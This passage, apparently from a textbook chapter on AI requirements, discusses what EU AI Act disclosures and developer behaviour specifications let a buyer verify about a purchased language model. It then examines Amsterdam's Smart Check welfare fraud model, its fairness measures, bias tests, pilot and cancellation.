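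A more basic problem is that these documents describe what a developer did, while a requirement states what somebody needs. "The model shall have 1.3 billion parameters" is worded as a requirement, but no borrower needs a particular number of parameters. Information about the model's limitations, which two of the templates handled badly, would be more useful to the lender. For example, if a supplier tested its model only in English, the lender should test the assistant in every language its customers use.

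### What suppliers must disclose

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give some information to companies that build on those models. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, licence and acceptable use rules, and the type, origin and curation of its data. Suppliers may still protect trade secrets.

A voluntary code of practice contains a *Model Documentation Form* that specifies who receives each item:

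| Information about the data | Companies that build on the model | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Type, such as text or images | Yes | Yes |
| Category of source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning and other processing | Yes | Yes |
| How the supplier obtained and selected the data | No | Yes |
| Scope, such as subjects and regions | No | Yes |
| Methods for dealing with bias | No | Yes |

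The lender would need the last three items to judge whether the data suited its customers.

Suppliers must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One of the template's stated purposes is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data. But suppliers don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and they need to report the amount of data only in three very broad bands. For text, the top band is above 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppliers do have to list the internet domains they scraped most, up to the top 10% by amount of content. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, though suppliers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

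OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places the text in the top band and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. In the part of the template for domains, OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is similarly general, though it names some of the less common languages in the data, such as Basque and Breton.

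Researchers in Dublin grade these summaries for transparency and usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five in January 2026. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The French developer Pleias got an A+ for both, so a supplier can evidently complete the template well. These grades are not legal findings. Apart from the grades, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the suppliers had named the specific websites they crawled.

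A lender whose supplier withholds information can complain to the EU's AI Office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent suppliers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and opened a reporting channel for companies that build on their models.

### What developers publish about intended behaviour

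Some developers also publish how they want their models to behave. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Companies building on Claude can use the constitution as a reference (InfoQ, 2026), though Anthropic acknowledges that the model's outputs may not match it.

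Such documents give a buyer claims to test. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements taken from the developers' guidelines. It generated prompts for each statement and had each developer's own model judge the answers. Even by this lenient standard, it found consistency gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI has tested its own models against the Model Spec and reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Newer models may do better, but the lender can't assume that each new version will.

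These rates also come from OpenAI's test cases. A model could comply with every general principle and still give the wrong deadline for an appeal.

### How much a buyer can verify

Suppose the lender wrote four requirements for the supplier's training data:

| Requirement | What the lender can find out | What it can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Enough text in every language its customers use | OpenAI states "substantial representation across EU official languages", without amounts | Ask the same questions in each language and compare pass rates |
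| None of the lender's test questions | Common Crawl is a source, but the summary gives no version | Keep the questions unpublished and add new ones every quarter |
| No conversations with the lender's customers | The supplier's general policy on user data | Forbid it in the contract, and remove names before sending text to the model |
| No prejudice against group B | Almost nothing, since methods for dealing with bias go only to authorities | Ask pairs of questions that differ only in signs of group membership |

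The lender can't verify any of the four from what suppliers disclose. It can more easily use disclosures to rule a model out. For example, Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5's training data contained no audio or video, so a lender that required a model trained on recorded speech could reject it. Documents about intended behaviour don't help with data requirements, because a developer can use many different datasets to train a model to behave as described.

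Testing is a good substitute for the first and last requirements, since the lender cares more about the answers than the data behind them. It doesn't work for the third, because no set of questions can show that a supplier never trained on a customer's messages. For that requirement, the lender has to rely on the contract or avoid sending private details.

### Are data requirements obsolete?

Data requirements still matter for software of this kind, but the buyer can't choose the training data or see them. The model can answer questions about loans without a single labelled example from the lender, and if it passes the tests, the origin of its abilities may seem irrelevant. A requirement on the training data that nobody can check or enforce gives false assurance, and the lender should move it to the contract or drop it.

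But the tests are also data, so their questions need the same attention to coverage and correct labels as the loan records did. If the scoring guide still gives 14 days as the deadline for appeals, the team will adjust the assistant until it reliably gives the wrong answer. Alenezi also counts the documents a model retrieves among the things that determine a system's behaviour. The European Commission left them out of the mandatory summary because the law mentions only "training", but it acknowledges that they may significantly influence a model's outputs. When a team buys a model, its data requirements therefore mostly shift to tests and retrieved documents rather than disappear.

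The change still leaves the buyer less able to find errors in the training data. The lender could find and correct one branch's wrong default labels before training its loan model, but it can't look for a similar mistake in a supplier's data. It will find the effects only if a tester happens to ask the right question or a customer complains.

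## Checking the requirements in a pilot: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Whether a team trains a model or buys one, somebody who didn't write the requirements should review them before the software affects anyone. A pilot, a limited trial on real cases, can then test what the review couldn't. Amsterdam piloted a model in 2023 that selected welfare applications for investigation, and then abandoned it.

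### Reviewing the requirements before launch

The reviewer asks the same questions about every requirement. For the invented lender's fairness requirement, the answers are:

| Question | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Which value, policy or law does it come from? | Fairness, the top-ranked core value, and the law against discrimination |
| Who owns it? | The board's ethics leader |
| What are the test and the threshold? | Wrongful refusal rates in groups A and B differ by at most five percentage points |
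| What happens if the model fails? | The lender doesn't release it, or withdraws it if it is already in use |
| Do the data for the test exist? | Yes for past borrowers, no for people whom staff refused |
| What would reopen the requirement? | A new version of the model, a new kind of applicant, a change in the law, or several successful appeals with the same cause |

Traceability lets the reviewer see which value would lose its protection if somebody dropped a test, and which values have no test. The lender has no test for financial security, and nobody has defined the "essential bills" that a borrower must still be able to pay or named an owner. The reviewer sends the requirement back, and the lender adds a test. In at least 198 of 200 files that the model recommends approving, the applicant's income after the repayment must cover the debt advisers' estimate of rent, food and energy costs.

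The reviewer also finds a reopening event that nobody could detect in time. The lender planned to reconsider its fairness trade-off if either group's default rate changed by two percentage points. But it learns that rate only after two years, and among 1,000 loans from group B, chance alone can move the rate by about 2.5 points. The lender could instead watch early missed payments and combine data from several quarters to reduce the effect of chance.

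The lender can't run some tests before the pilot. For example, it can't measure how quickly it answers appeals until somebody has appealed. For these tests, the reviewer checks that the pilot will be long enough and include enough people.

Such reviews often find gaps in real systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied a framework that the court had developed because the government had no list of basic requirements. The full report, published in Dutch by the court (Algemene Rekenkamer), found that only three of the nine algorithms met the framework's requirements. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covered 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems.

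### What Amsterdam set out to do

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a feature by reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project to its end. When the design work began, caseworkers read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

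The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection, which can follow when the city pays benefits in error and then demands them back.

The city also adopted policies to protect applicants. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an enforcement employee would check each application the model flagged, a second would investigate it if necessary, and a third, from another department, would make the final decision. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and used the Court of Audit's framework. It also chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each input affects the score.

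### Fifteen features and 3,400 past investigations

The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged applications with a score above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes several problems with these data. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned the caseworkers' prejudices. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

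A difference that large can make test results misleading. In one set of Lighthouse's figures, the first model flagged about 44% of the Dutch applicants who deserved investigation and 26% of those who didn't, and about 40% of its flags were wrong. If the same model screened 1,000 people of whom only 7% deserved investigation, it would flag about 31 correctly and about 240 wrongly, so almost 90% of its flags would be wrong. The pilot's results were much less extreme, but a requirement for test data with a realistic mix of applications would have exposed the risk before the city used the model on anyone.

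### Choosing a fairness measure

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who didn't deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

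The city decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected another measure, the proportion of flags that were wrong, because it thought this was too concerned with efficiency. By that measure, the model looked worse for Dutch applicants, even though it wrongly flagged a larger proportion of non-Dutch applicants.

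The false positive share is a reasonable choice, and it has a practical advantage. Investigators only need to recheck the applications the model flags, whereas the last measure in the table also requires knowing how many of the others were in order. But the two can differ a lot. If w is the share of a group that deserves investigation, then

false positive share = (1 − w) × false positive rate,

where the false positive rate is the last measure in the table. In these figures, w was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Even if the city had equalised the false positive share exactly, the model would have flagged non-Dutch people who had done nothing wrong about 31% more often than Dutch people who had done nothing wrong.

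With real applications, the choice would probably matter less. If 5% of one group and 7% of the other deserved investigation, the same calculation would give a difference of only about 2%. The labels were a more serious problem. If caseworkers had been too ready to call migrants' applications suspicious, some wrongful flags would have counted as correct, and every measure based on those labels would have understated the bias.

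### The first bias and the attempt to correct it

The city tested the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The share of false positives was 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one, and 14% higher for men than for women. *The Fairness Handbook*, published by the City of Amsterdam in May 2022, warned that models often become biased by using sensitive information such as age or gender, but Smart Check was biased even though it used neither.

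The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly selecting women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. Without this comparison, the city could easily have assumed that the model's bias came from its caseworkers.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western nationals' applications labeled "investigation worthy" and less to non-Western nationals' applications with that label. For applications labeled not worth investigating, they did the reverse. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants had the label "investigation worthy". If the less common label in each group counts 1.25 times and the more common one about 0.83 times, the weighted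 rate is 50% in both groups. The model is then less likely to treat signs of a migration background as signs of risk.

On the earlier applications, the correction made the false positive share almost equal for Western and non-Western nationals, and internal tests found that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as expected given the known conflict between fairness measures. The bias against full-time parents also increased. The city didn't notice this because it didn't include whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

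### The people who would be investigated

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it.

Goelzer (2024) summarises the council's objections in *Slimme Check*, an account for the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam. The council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk. It also objected to using so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms. It put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3% and called the model disproportionate.

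In response, the city removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It defended the project's proportionality in the register by arguing that a better model would lead to fewer needless investigations. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the project, because its members felt too strongly about the welfare system and feared another scandal. An earlier algorithm in the national childcare benefits system had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

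The city's reply on proportionality is only partly convincing. The council's 3% figure covers only fraud, while the model also looked for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, so it could have been useful to more people than that. But the pilot still had to test whether the model would reduce needless investigations. And removing age from the model couldn't satisfy people who objected to any model scoring applicants.

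The council's objection was also legal. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, explains that a practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group must have a legitimate aim and suitable means. The means must also be necessary, so the benefit must justify the intrusion and there must be no less intrusive method. Fairness measures can't settle whether a practice meets these conditions. In 2020, a court in The Hague had already ruled that SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful because it violated the right to private life (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026).

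Adding safeguards might not have changed the Participation Council's mind. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and didn't change their basic opposition to it. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in development. Amsterdam did that, but did not ask the Participation Council for advice until about two years after design began. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

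### The pilot

Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model during the pilot. The accounts disagree on the exact dates, which fall between April and August 2023. The results by group were:

| Comparison | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting, on earlier applications | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch | Wrongly selected Dutch people more often | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more often | About equal | Wrongly flagged Dutch people more often |
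| Women and men | Wrongly selected women more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often | Still wrongly flagged men more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the 0.56 cut-off was too low for real applications. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer of them, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The bias in the pilot resembled that of the caseworkers, so part of it may have come from the mix of applications or from how investigators judged them.

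The sample may also have been too small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a gap of 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about three points. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would have been just large enough to rule out chance. If the city had specified in its plan the gap it wanted to detect, it could have calculated how long the pilot needed to run.

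According to the account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. This contradicts what the reporters found, possibly because the sources also disagree about the comparison between the two methods. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center's feature describes a human reviewing each application at the same time.

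The reporters' figures have limitations. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that the organisation knows of. The city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results, but the differences didn't change the main findings.

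### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on its AI systems, recommended ending the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it was useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It had projected yearly savings of more than four times that amount, but the pilot gave little reason to expect them.

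No test can make it certain that a model doesn't discriminate. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts said that preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible and that one can only really establish it after it has happened. The city needed to decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate, and how sure it had to be that the true gap was smaller. In October 2023, after the pilot, the city executive promised to discuss this with the council in the first half of 2024. Its letter to the city's audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), also included a promise that high-risk algorithms would in future need the executive's approval. The audit office had judged that the city's rules for algorithms sufficiently addressed 49 of 61 relevant risks.

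### Which requirements worked

The city did many things that a careful reviewer would want to see. It chose a fairness measure for a stated reason, and tested the model without affecting applicants before the pilot began. It measured its caseworkers' bias and published a description of the system. The team also knew that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias. But several requirements were incomplete:

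| Subject | What the city had | What seems to have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A measure, with results for several groups | A maximum gap, and a check on parents |
| Effectiveness | A goal of fewer and better-targeted investigations | A minimum improvement, and a clear comparison with caseworkers |
| Data | 3,400 past investigations | Test data with a realistic mix of applications |
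| Necessity | An argument that a better model would be proportionate | Evidence that milder methods wouldn't work |
| Consequence of failure | An understanding that uncorrected bias would end the project | A written rule on which results would stop the pilot |

The city should also have reviewed the requirements at three other points, but apparently didn't. Reweighting the data created a new model, so the developers should have repeated the bias tests on every group that might be affected, including parents. When the city moved from past investigations to live applications, it should have reconsidered the cut-off. After the Participation Council's letter, it should have reconsidered whether to use a model at all. The city abolished the council soon after the pilot, on a proposal of 12 December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), so the council can't raise that question again if a similar project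 starts.

### Success, failure or the wrong project

Smart Check was arguably a success for testing, because Amsterdam tried a risky idea on a limited scale, found that it didn't work and stopped before it could harm many more people. The city deserves credit for that, especially since Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its own welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups.

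De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the project was wrong from the start. De Zwart said it was "fundamentally a bad idea", even though the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend. He asked why the city didn't look for people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally. She also thought the city had never settled what it considered bias or when profiling was justified, because these were political questions that no checklist could answer.

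Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, was uneasy about stopping the pilot because doing so returned the work to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Their concerns are a good reason to correct the caseworkers' bias, but they give little reason to keep the model, which had been no better at finding the right applications and also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

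On balance, the tests worked, but the early specification failed to address the model's purpose adequately. The city needed a pilot to learn that the bias would reverse on live applications, but it could have asked beforehand whether investigating fewer applicants required a model and how much bias it would accept. The Participation Council had objected to the model's purpose a year before the pilot, when stopping would have cost less.

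Another flaw in the fairness requirement was that it covered only the model, so it no longer applied once the city withdrew the model. A limit on wrongful investigations, whether started by software or staff, would still apply to the caseworkers. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by the time of the 2025 feature.
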